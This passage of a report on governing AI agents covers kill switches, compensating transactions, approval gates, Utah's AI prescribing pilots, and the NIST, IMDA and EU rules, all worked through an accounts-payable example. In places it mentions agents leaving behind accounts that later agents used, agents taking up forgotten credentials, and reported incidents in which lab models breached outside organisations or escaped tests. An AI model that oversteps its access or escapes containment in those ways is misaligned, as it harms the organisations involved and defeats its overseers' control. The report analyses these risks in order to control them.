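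Stopping an agent can leave work half finished. The agent may have paid the pump supplier but not yet marked the invoice as paid, so the next run would pay it again. To prevent this, the gate can give each payment a reference based on the invoice and refuse a second payment with the same reference. Before anyone restarts the agent, a clerk should compare the gate's log with the bank statement and finish or reverse each incomplete job.

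Sub-agents may keep working after their parent stops, using any capability tokens it gave them. A record of delegations like the one in *Overlaying Governance* would let the gate refuse their requests as soon as someone withdraws the parent's permissions. The company must also look for anything the agent left behind, such as scheduled tasks, messages waiting in another program's queue, or accounts like those that later agents found and used in UK AISI's test.

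Some stops can be automatic. In Claude Code's auto mode, if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, the agent has to go back to asking its user to approve actions. The accounts department could suspend payments after three refusals by the gate, although a fraudster could then halt the department's work by sending a few bad invoices.

Surveys suggest that an agent can usually do damage much faster than an organisation can stop it. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* reports that only 32% of organisations can automatically detect and contain an agent's out-of-scope action within minutes, while 55% need hours and manual work. *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that detection and response take an average of 15 hours, based on a survey of 600 security chiefs for the security company Trellix.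 A delay that long can fall across two days, so an agent could reach the daily cap on the manufacturer's euro account twice before it is stopped.

Researchers have paid little attention to this problem. Chen and colleagues reviewed 50 papers on agent security in *Clawed and Dangerous* and counted 11 about attacks, 12 about defences and only two about operations. They list the withdrawal of permissions among the field's weak points. A company can at least run its own drill, in which someone orders a stop without warning and measures how long it takes for every agent to stop.

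### Undoing what it did

Backups work for records that the company controls. If the agent damages the supplier register at ten and someone notices at three, an administrator can restore last night's copy, but that would also erase every genuine change the clerks had made since it was made. A log of each change and the value it replaced would let the administrator reverse only the agent's changes. The agent must not have permission to alter the backup or the log.

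With delayed execution, the company holds an action for a while before it takes effect. If the gate releases all payments at four o'clock, a clerk can cancel any of them before then without involving the bank or the supplier. This gives her time to notice a mistake, but suppliers may have to wait a few hours for their money.

After an action has taken effect, the company may need a compensating transaction, a second action that counteracts the first. Bookkeepers have long corrected a wrong entry by adding an opposite one. *Sagas* (1987), by Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem, extended the idea to computer systems by dividing a long job into steps and giving each one a compensating step. If the job fails after the third step, the system runs the compensating steps for those three in reverse order. An agent handling an invoice, for example, might record the debt, pay it and mark the invoice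 as settled. To undo this, the company would reopen the invoice, get the money back and reverse the entry for the debt.

Whether the company can get its money back depends on who has it. If the agent pays the pump supplier $24,000 instead of $22,800, the company can ask its bank to recall the payment, or the supplier can deduct $1,200 from the next bill. The supplier wants to keep a customer and the amount is not in dispute, so the company will probably lose only some time. A fraudster will move the money as soon as it arrives, which is within ten seconds for a euro instant payment, so the bank may find nothing left to recall.

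An email containing the plumber's bank details is harder to undo than a payment, even if the recipient is honest. The pump supplier can return $1,200, and both companies can confirm that the balance is right. The supplier can also delete the email, but it can't prove that nobody copied or remembers the account number. The plumber can limit further harm by opening a new account, but that doesn't make the old details private again.

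### Where to put the approval

A company can review an action afterwards if it will notice any mistake in time to undo it. Otherwise, someone needs to approve the action first. A ten-minute delay on outgoing email is little use to a company that takes 15 hours to notice a problem. An overpayment to a regular supplier can wait for the monthly accounts, because the supplier will still be there to refund it.

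Whether a review is worth its cost also depends on the amount at stake. Suppose a clerk costs $30 an hour, so that a two-minute review costs $1. If one in every 100 payments of $500 to regular suppliers is wrong and the company recovers 95% of the money, the average permanent loss is 25 cents per payment, so even a clerk who caught every error would cost more than she saved. Now suppose that one in 100 payments of $22,800 to newly changed accounts goes to a fraudster and the company recovers nothing. The average loss is $228 per payment, and even a clerk with the 13.6% catch rate of Anthropic's testers would save about $31 for each $1 review.

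The accounts department should therefore require approval for payments to new or changed accounts and for emails that send personal data outside the company. It can let the agent search records and draft replies without approval. Small payments to long-standing suppliers can go out at four o'clock and be checked the next morning. IMDA similarly recommends approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, partly because constant oversight of every agent is impractical.

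### Utah's prescribing pilot

A company can also start by requiring human approval for every action and relax the requirement as evidence accumulates. Utah is trying this with medical prescriptions. On 5 October 2026, the start-up Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which an AI system prescribes acne treatments to adults who have not visited a doctor. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that the system can choose only from preapproved treatments applied to the skin. It can't treat severe acne.

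| Stage | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100 | Every prescription, before the patient receives it |
| 2 | 500 | Prescriptions already issued, every day |
| 3 | Later patients | A sample of prescriptions already issued, every week |

In some reports, the second stage ends at the 500th patient. But according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Nolla's chief medical adviser says it covers roughly the next 500 patients, which would end it at about the 600th.

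The limits on treatments matter most in the second stage, when a patient may have the cream before a doctor sees the prescription. Daily review makes sense if one day of the wrong cream does little harm, but would be much riskier for a drug whose first dose could cause serious harm. Patients also check in every week, and the company refers those who aren't improving to a clinician. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) forbids Nolla from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for harm from the system's outputs, so the company keeps a financial reason to be careful as reviews become less frequent.

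Critics object to this way of reducing supervision. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, warned in a letter about Utah's pilots that human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous". The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) had already called for the immediate suspension of an earlier pilot, in which the company Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions. The board worried that patients could stay on outdated treatments for months or years without an assessment.

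### Evidence for each loosening

A hundred patients are too few to rule out rare, serious mistakes. If none occur in the first stage, the true rate could still be as high as 3% by the rule of three, and if none occur in 600 patients, it could be as high as 0.5%. The first stage can reveal common faults, and Nolla says it tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. Those cases help only to the extent that they resemble the patients who now use the app.

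The reports on Nolla define its stages by numbers of patients. In another pilot, the company Legion uses AI to renew psychiatric prescriptions. For this pilot, the Utah Office of AI Policy also published standards for how often the AI must agree with doctors. Agreement must exceed 98% on the first 250 requests, which doctors review in advance, and 99% on the next 1,000, which they review afterwards. After that, doctors check a random sample each month. The first standard allows at most four disagreements, but a system with four could still have a true disagreement rate of about 3.6%.

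High agreement also proves little if the doctors aren't paying attention. Suppose an AI system is wrong in 10% of cases, and reviewers notice only 13.6% of its mistakes. They would disagree with it in about 1.4% of cases, so the system would pass the first standard with 98.6% agreement. Doctors may well be more careful than Anthropic's testers, and planting errors would test whether they are. Some doctors could also make their own decision before seeing the AI's.

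Doctronic's agreement rate depends on how disagreement is counted. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company's doctors agreed with 91% of the renewals the system recommended. A second doctor then reviewed the cases in which the first had asked for more information. In 97% of all cases, at least one of the two considered the renewal appropriate. Because the second doctor saw only the disagreements, the second review could only raise the figure. A fairer check would also send some of the agreed cases to a second doctor. Utah has started an independent review.

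The seriousness of each disagreement matters as well. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page, Doctronic rated none of its early disagreements above "minor-to-moderate risk". One dangerous combination of drugs is more worrying than ten disagreements over the length of a prescription, and it should stop a system from advancing whatever its average score. After seven months, Doctronic was still in its first stage, with a doctor authorising every request.

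Evidence for one group of patients may not hold for another. Nolla's adviser hopes to extend the service to patients aged 13 and over. Teenagers should then have their own first stage, because results from adults provide little evidence about mistakes specific to younger patients.

It should also be possible to tighten supervision again. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Regulatory Relief for AI-in-Healthcare Products* asks applicants to provide benchmarks for moving between phases and a procedure for returning to an earlier phase if results get worse. Doctors who check only a small sample may be slow to notice a decline. If they check 20 out of 200 prescriptions a week and a new fault affects 1% of them, they have an 18% chance of seeing it in the first week. After ten weeks the chance is 87%, but by then about 20 patients have received a faulty prescription.

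Some events should therefore bring back full review immediately, without waiting for results from the sample. For the manufacturer, these would include a new model, a new tool or a change in how a large supplier sends invoices. A clerk could then approve every payment again until the agent had processed enough invoices after the change. Some of those invoices could contain planted errors, to check that the clerk was still reading them.

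## Turning technical limits into legal duties and standards

Utah's officials could check which treatments Nolla's system was able to choose and when doctors would review its choices, without needing to know what it would prescribe to each patient. Regulators could treat other agents similarly, by requiring a company to set limits, show that they work and keep records, even if nobody can predict what the agent will do within those limits.

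### Duties that need no forecast

Suppose a regulator asks the manufacturer to declare what its accounts-payable agent can do with the euro account. The manufacturer might state that the agent can make up to 20 payments a day, of at most €500 each, to accounts on the supplier register. An inspector can check this without estimating how often the agent makes mistakes. For example, she can request a payment of €501 and see whether the bank refuses it.

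The declaration has to cover the agent's authority as well as its permissions. Otherwise it would leave out the old program through which a fraudster could add an account to the register.

A regulator could impose five other duties of this kind:

| Duty | Who can meet it | How an inspector can check |
|---|---|---|
| Declare the range of actions | The manufacturer, with a list of tools from the software firm | Compare the declaration with the settings at the bank and in the company's systems |
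| Show that the gate holds | Whoever runs the gate, such as the bank for the payment cap | Attempt forbidden actions and read the gate's code |
| Keep logs | Whoever runs the gate | Pick payments from the bank statement and find the matching entries |
| Name a responsible person | The manufacturer | Ask that person to stop the agent, and time it |
| Report incidents | The manufacturer for its own losses; the developer for faults that several customers report | Compare the reports with logs and suppliers' complaints |
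| Pass on information | The developer and the software firm | Ask which known faults and changes they have told customers about |

These duties reduce the problem Fraser and Suzor identified, in which one party has the knowledge and another has the control. The accounts manager can find out what the bank lets the agent do and can change it, so it is fair to hold her company responsible for the range of actions it allowed.

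One case study in IMDA's framework combines several of these duties. Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director issues a digital credential stating which employee records the agent may use, which expenses it may accept and the most it may pay in total. Secure hardware blocks any action outside those limits and logs every step, including blocked actions. An inspector could read the limits in one place and see who set them. The case study does not report any attempts to break the system, and Terminal 3 sells data protection technology.

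In another case study, Knovel Engineering, a Singapore consultancy, tested whether an agent at the property company City Developments showed users only the data they had a right to see. The testers used seven accounts across four areas of the business and asked increasingly indirect questions, for example asking about a hotel's revenue from a property user's account. They also gave the agent partly correct guesses about its hidden instructions to see whether it would correct them. A regulator could require tests like this before a company deploys an agent. Anderson's warning still applies, because a failed attack shows only that these testers did not find a way in. For a payment gate, the inspector should also read the code.

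Incident reporting needs a new definition of "incident". *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Lam, 2026) reviews more than 80 responses to a US government request for views on agent security. Anthropic and Microsoft said that the government's existing definitions do not fit cases where an agent causes harm using permissions it legitimately holds. When the accounts-payable agent sends $22,800 to the wrong supplier, nobody has broken into the system. A definition based on results would cover this payment, for example by counting any transfer of money or personal data to the wrong recipient as an incident.

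A regulator could also ask how many actions the gate refused. The gate records refusals automatically, so the company could not avoid knowing about them by monitoring less. However, the company could reduce the number by giving the agent wider permissions.

### Singapore's framework

IMDA's framework is the most detailed government guidance on agents discussed here. Version 1.5, published in May 2026 and updated in June, takes account of comments from more than 60 companies. It has four parts:

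- **Assess and limit risks beforehand.** Decide whether the task suits an agent, then limit its tools, permissions and autonomy.
- **Make people accountable.** Divide responsibilities within the organisation and with suppliers, and check that human oversight works.
- **Use technical controls.** Build in limits, test the agent, introduce it gradually and monitor it.
- **Help users act responsibly.** Tell them what the agent can do and whom to contact if it goes wrong, and train those who work with it.

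The framework advises organisations to "prefer deterministic rather than non-deterministic limits". A deterministic limit gives the same answer to the same request every time. If an agent should not use a tool, the organisation should block the tool instead of instructing the agent not to use it. If the agent has to follow a procedure, the organisation should build the order of steps into the software. IMDA makes an exception for risks that are hard to define with fixed rules, such as harmful content, where checking with another model may work best. It recommends extra monitoring or human review wherever a limit is less reliable.

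IMDA recommends that contracts with suppliers cover security, performance and data protection. A company should also ask whether a product gives each agent its own identity and logs the agent's use of tools. If it doesn't, the company can choose another product or keep the agent away from sensitive data. By default, the drug company MSD allows agents built into outside software to operate only within that software. This protects MSD even when a supplier won't explain how its agent works.

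In the part about users, IMDA warns that staff may forget how to do a job once agents take over the entry-level work. If the manufacturer's clerks can no longer match invoices by hand, stopping the agent will also stop payments to suppliers, so managers will hesitate to do it. A company therefore needs people who can take over the work when an agent is stopped.

The framework is voluntary and sets no penalties, and most of its advice concerns what organisations "should consider". This leaves them considerable freedom. In one of its case studies, Stability Solutions, which builds data infrastructure, runs 26 internal agents in a system designed to access as much information as possible so that it can coordinate different teams. That is hard to reconcile with the framework's advice to give each agent only the access its task needs. However, the company restricted the data available to its first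 public-facing agent and had staff vet outsiders' messages before the agent received them.

### NIST's unanswered question

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes security standards that many companies adopt. Its cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, began work on agents in February 2026 with a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. In it, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how to set least privilege for an agent whose actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". They also ask how an agent can prove its authority, how to keep logs that nobody can secretly alter, and how to trace an action back to a person's approval.

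The planned project would build working examples from commercial products and publish a practical guide. It would start with agents inside organisations, where the owner has more control, and leave out agents from untrusted outside sources. The guide could therefore help the manufacturer manage its own agent, but would not help it decide how far to trust the pump supplier's billing agent.

The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference listing. NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project's web page, offers a summary of the comments and invites more, but the centre has yet to publish a draft project description. ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", which a September 2026 executive order told US agencies to use in place of "AI".)

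A later NIST blog post by two members of the team, *Back to the Future*, describes common mistakes. People share their own passwords with agents, so no one can tell from the records whether a person or an agent acted. Companies also give agents long-lived access keys that work for anyone who obtains them. The post warns that even an agent with narrow permissions may find forgotten credentials and use them to gain more access. A company that declares an agent's range of actions should therefore search for old passwords and keys the agent could reach.

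The post recommends short-lived, narrow permissions and points to standards that can express them. An ordinary login permission might specify only "payments". A newer standard, Rich Authorization Requests, lets a program request permission to pay $22,800 to one supplier. Another specification, Transaction Tokens, is meant to help ensure that authority shrinks as one agent delegates to the next. These standards let a company write down a narrow permission, but someone still has to decide which permission an unpredictable task needs, and that question, raised in the concept paper, remains open.

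NIST is also adapting its main catalogue of security controls through "overlays", which select and adjust controls for a particular kind of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, a page last updated on 20 October 2026, lists proposed overlays for single agents and for teams of agents. It offers a draft outline only for predictive AI, a different kind of system that makes forecasts or classifications.

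Wallsten and Lam found that most companies that answered the government's separate request on agent security wanted NIST to extend its existing frameworks instead of creating a new one. Several, including the AI search company Perplexity and the security firm CrowdStrike, called for at least one layer of fixed rules outside the model. Some of these companies sell security products and may benefit from such a requirement, but the experiments with outside gates described earlier also support the recommendation.

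### Reed and colleagues' proposals

Reed and colleagues propose that regulators bring AI suppliers under the rules that govern their customers, judge agents against human performance, and supervise those agents while they are running.

Regulators could impose duties on AI suppliers indirectly, through their customers' contracts. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) already requires financial firms to make sure that their outsourcing providers disclose important developments, cooperate with the regulator and allow access to data and premises. This encouraged providers to offer special terms for financial customers. The precedent is promising because no customer had to negotiate those terms from scratch. The manufacturer has little bargaining power over an AI developer, but if every customer had to obtain the same information, developers would have a reason to provide it as standard.

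Contracts work best for facts a supplier already has, such as a list of tools or a known weakness. A developer can promise to report a model update within a day, but it can't honestly promise that the updated model will never misread an invoice.

The UK could also regulate the largest suppliers directly. Since 2025 the Treasury has been able to designate a company as a "critical third party" if its failure could threaten the financial system. Such a company must assess itself every year, test how it would handle different disasters and practise its response to incidents. Reed and colleagues expect major AI providers to come under these rules. They also point out difficulties, including objections from foreign governments, conflicting national rules and a shortage of expertise among regulators. They suggest that regulators might require AI companies to analyse the wider risks themselves. That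 would use the best available expertise, but it would also let those companies judge risks they profit from creating.

The second proposal, that an agent should do at least as well as a human, has a precedent in the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which compares self-driving cars with "careful and competent human drivers". This standard is easy to understand, but a regulator who wants evidence before an agent starts work needs a forecast of its performance. Suppose clerks make a serious mistake on one invoice in 1,000. By the rule of three, the manufacturer would need about 3,000 test invoices without a serious mistake to show with 95% confidence that its agent is no worse. An agent exactly as good as the clerks would pass that test only 5% of the time. The manufacturer could allow a few mistakes in a much longer test, but the test invoices would still have to resemble future ones.

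An agent could also match the clerks' error rate and still be more dangerous, because it might make all its mistakes on one day, at every company that uses it. The standard is useful for judging a single disputed payment, but it does not replace a limit on total losses.

Under the third proposal, reviewers would have access to live logs and possibly the power to suspend an agent. Reed and colleagues think only automated systems could carry out this kind of review at the necessary scale. They cite the Mills Review, a 2026 report for the FCA, which recommended that the regulator develop its own supervisory agents. Such a system could detect that the same model update had caused problems at 50 banks, a pattern no single bank could see.

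A supervisory agent would be a poor substitute for limits at each company. If a faulty agent makes one payment of €500 every second and the supervisor suspends it after five minutes, €150,000 will have left the account. The daily cap of €10,000 would stop the payments after 20 seconds. A supervisory agent can also be wrong or be misled by planted text, so its power to suspend would need limits too. Wrongly stopping every payments agent at a large bank could do more harm than the fault it was meant to prevent.

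### Approving changes in advance

Regulators can approve a range of changes to medical software in advance. In December 2022, the US Congress authorised the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with a medical device. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without asking for approval each time.

In its final guidance on AI software, issued in December 2024, the FDA asks companies for a plan that describes the changes they expect to make, explains how they will develop and test each one, and assesses the benefits and risks. For example, the maker of software that detects strokes on brain scans might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners, and would state in advance how many strokes the retrained version must detect. If the new version fails the test, the company can't release it under the plan. Changes outside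 the plan, such as using the software to look for tumours, will generally need a new application.

A similar plan for the accounts-payable agent could let the company install a new model version if the payment gate stays the same and the agent passes an agreed test. The plan could also let the company lower a payment cap at any time, but require outside approval before anyone gives the agent a tool that edits the supplier register. The company could then improve the agent without a regulator reviewing every update.

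The comparison is limited because a medical software company tests a change before releasing it, whereas an agent can take a new sequence of steps in the middle of a task, when the company has no time to run a test. A change control plan can therefore govern new versions of an agent, but its individual actions have to be governed by a gate. The FDA also reviews the plan before the device goes on sale, while no regulator approves accounts-payable agents.

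IMDA recommends that companies apply the same idea internally by deciding in advance which events will lead to a review, such as a model update, a modified tool or a drop in performance. Small changes to an agent's instructions can get a light review, while a new model or more autonomy may need a full one. This costs less than outside approval, but it lets the company decide what counts as small.

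### How the EU AI Act reaches agents

The EU AI Act has no separate rules for agents. Its rules on general-purpose models apply to the developer of the model inside an agent. Its rules on high-risk systems will apply to the whole agent if it has a listed use, such as recruitment.

Developers of general-purpose models must document training and testing and give information to companies that build on the model. If a model poses systemic risk, the developer must also report serious incidents. Reed and colleagues point out that the information given to other companies will be generic. A developer can describe known biases in its training data, but it probably can't predict how the risks will differ between a bank in Frankfurt and one in London.

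Some of the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems do not depend on predicting how a system will behave. Article 12 requires a system to record events automatically, and Article 14 requires that people be able to interrupt it. These duties suit agents well, but the delay to the high-risk rules has postponed them too.

Other parts of the Act assume that a system stays much the same unless someone changes it. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini et al., 2026), cited by Reed and colleagues, uses the term "runtime behavioural drift" for shifts in an agent's behaviour as its interactions accumulate. An accounts-payable agent that remembers past disputes might handle an invoice differently in June than in January, even though nobody has updated the agent. The provider of a high-risk system must assess it before sale and again after a "substantial modification", but it is unclear whether drift would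 count as one.

The Act does allow planned changes. Under Article 43, if a high-risk system keeps learning after its release, changes that the provider set out in the original assessment are not substantial modifications. This rule resembles the FDA's plans and has the same weakness, because the provider has to describe the changes beforehand. Limits outside the agent are easier to assess because they, like the bank's list of permitted accounts, do not change when the agent's memory does.

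### The investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic

The first test of the EU's enforcement powers concerns the developers' own experiments. In October 2026, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the European Commission's AI Office had sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays the report, says the requests concern OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three other organisations. The companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said the questions covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models.

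The Commission was still assessing the companies' replies in early December, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Formal investigations could open that month, and fines could reach 3% of a company's yearly sales.

*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents at all. The dispute is partly about Article 2, which exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model or system goes on the market. A company could argue that a model which escapes during an internal test is still in development, however much damage it does outside.

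One reply is that the exemption covers only work before release, so it offers less protection if the model was already on sale. Another is that it excludes "testing in real world conditions". But the Act defines such testing as taking place outside a laboratory or simulated environment, and the companies intended their tests to be simulations. A court would have to decide whether the companies' intention matters more than what the agent actually reached. The Commission could also rely on Article 55, which requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess risks from development as well as from sale and use.

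An exemption for laboratory tests makes sense if the tests are contained. Lawmakers could require a developer claiming the exemption to show an inspector that its test environment has no route to outside systems. Researchers could still study dangerous behaviour without having to predict it, and would lose the exemption only if they failed to contain it.

### The US commitments

The United States has relied more on promises from large companies. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The deadlines implement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from 29 September.

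The companies are therefore due to hire auditors a month before the minimum standards exist. Until then, an auditor can check whether a company follows its own rules, but has no common standard for judging whether those rules are strict enough. The standards would be more useful if they required evidence about particular limits, such as the results of attempts to escape a test environment, rather than only a written policy on containment.

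The commitments apply only to the companies that signed them, not to the thousands of businesses that give agents access to their bank accounts. They are voluntary, so a company that misses a deadline does not break any law specific to AI. It could still violate US consumer law, which prohibits deceptive claims, if it falsely told customers that it had passed an audit.

### Box-ticking and cost

Reed and colleagues criticise the EU AI Act for encouraging companies to tick boxes. A regulator can confirm that a company ran a test and completed the required documents without judging whether either made the system safer. The effect on safety depends on how well lawmakers predicted which procedures would prevent harm.

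Duties based on limits are harder to satisfy with paperwork alone, because an inspector can test a limit by attempting a forbidden payment. But a manufacturer that set its own limits could comply by declaring that its agent may pay any amount to any account. The regulator would therefore also have to set some limits itself, such as a maximum loss or a ban on changing bank details without a person's approval. To set them, it would need to judge how much harm is acceptable, but not how often the agent will make mistakes.

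Compliance also costs small companies more relative to their size. Suppose an annual inspection of a payment gate costs $20,000. The manufacturer, with 50,000 invoices a year, would pay 40 cents an invoice, while a workshop with 1,000 would pay $20, probably more than the agent saves. Wallsten and Lam report that only one respondent, the App Association, directly raised the risk of shutting out small developers. A regulator could reduce the cost by inspecting shared gates. If a bank offers the same payment cap to all its business customers, one inspection could cover the cap for thousands of them, and each would have to check only its own settings.

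### Power over the gates

Shared gates are cheaper but give their owners power. A software firm that runs the gate for its customers' agents could block a rival's product and call it a safety measure. It could also charge for each action or learn its customers' prices from the logs. If the gate broke down, every customer's payments might stop at once. Even a sensible restriction can favour existing suppliers. MSD requires an outside agent to stay within its own software, which limits the damage the agent can do but also makes it harder to combine products from different companies.

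Wallsten and Lam think the market is currently too fragmented for one company to write the rules in its own favour. They worry more about how standards are set, especially for agent identity, where several companies are promoting their own designs. Everyone else will have to work with whichever design NIST chooses, which will give its owner a lasting advantage. NIST could reduce this risk by specifying what a gate must do and letting companies decide how to build it. Regulators could also require gate owners to apply the same rules to their own agents as to competitors' agents, and to let customers take their policies and logs to another provider.

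### How voluntary standards gain force

Singapore's framework and NIST's guidance have no penalties of their own, so a careless company can ignore them. Wallsten and Lam argue that such standards rarely stay voluntary in practice. Courts may use a NIST standard to decide whether a company was careful enough, government buyers may require it, and insurers may charge more without it. This is still a prediction for agents, because NIST has not finished the standards. If they did become binding in this way, the competitive problems would be harder to correct, since companies would have to follow a design that no legislature had chosen.

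A more specific standard will probably gain more force. If a supplier sued the manufacturer over a misdirected payment, advice that companies "should consider" access controls would help a court very little, because the manufacturer could say it had considered them. A standard requiring the bank to refuse payments to any account outside the supplier register would be much easier to apply, because the bank's records would show whether that limit was in place on the day of the payment.
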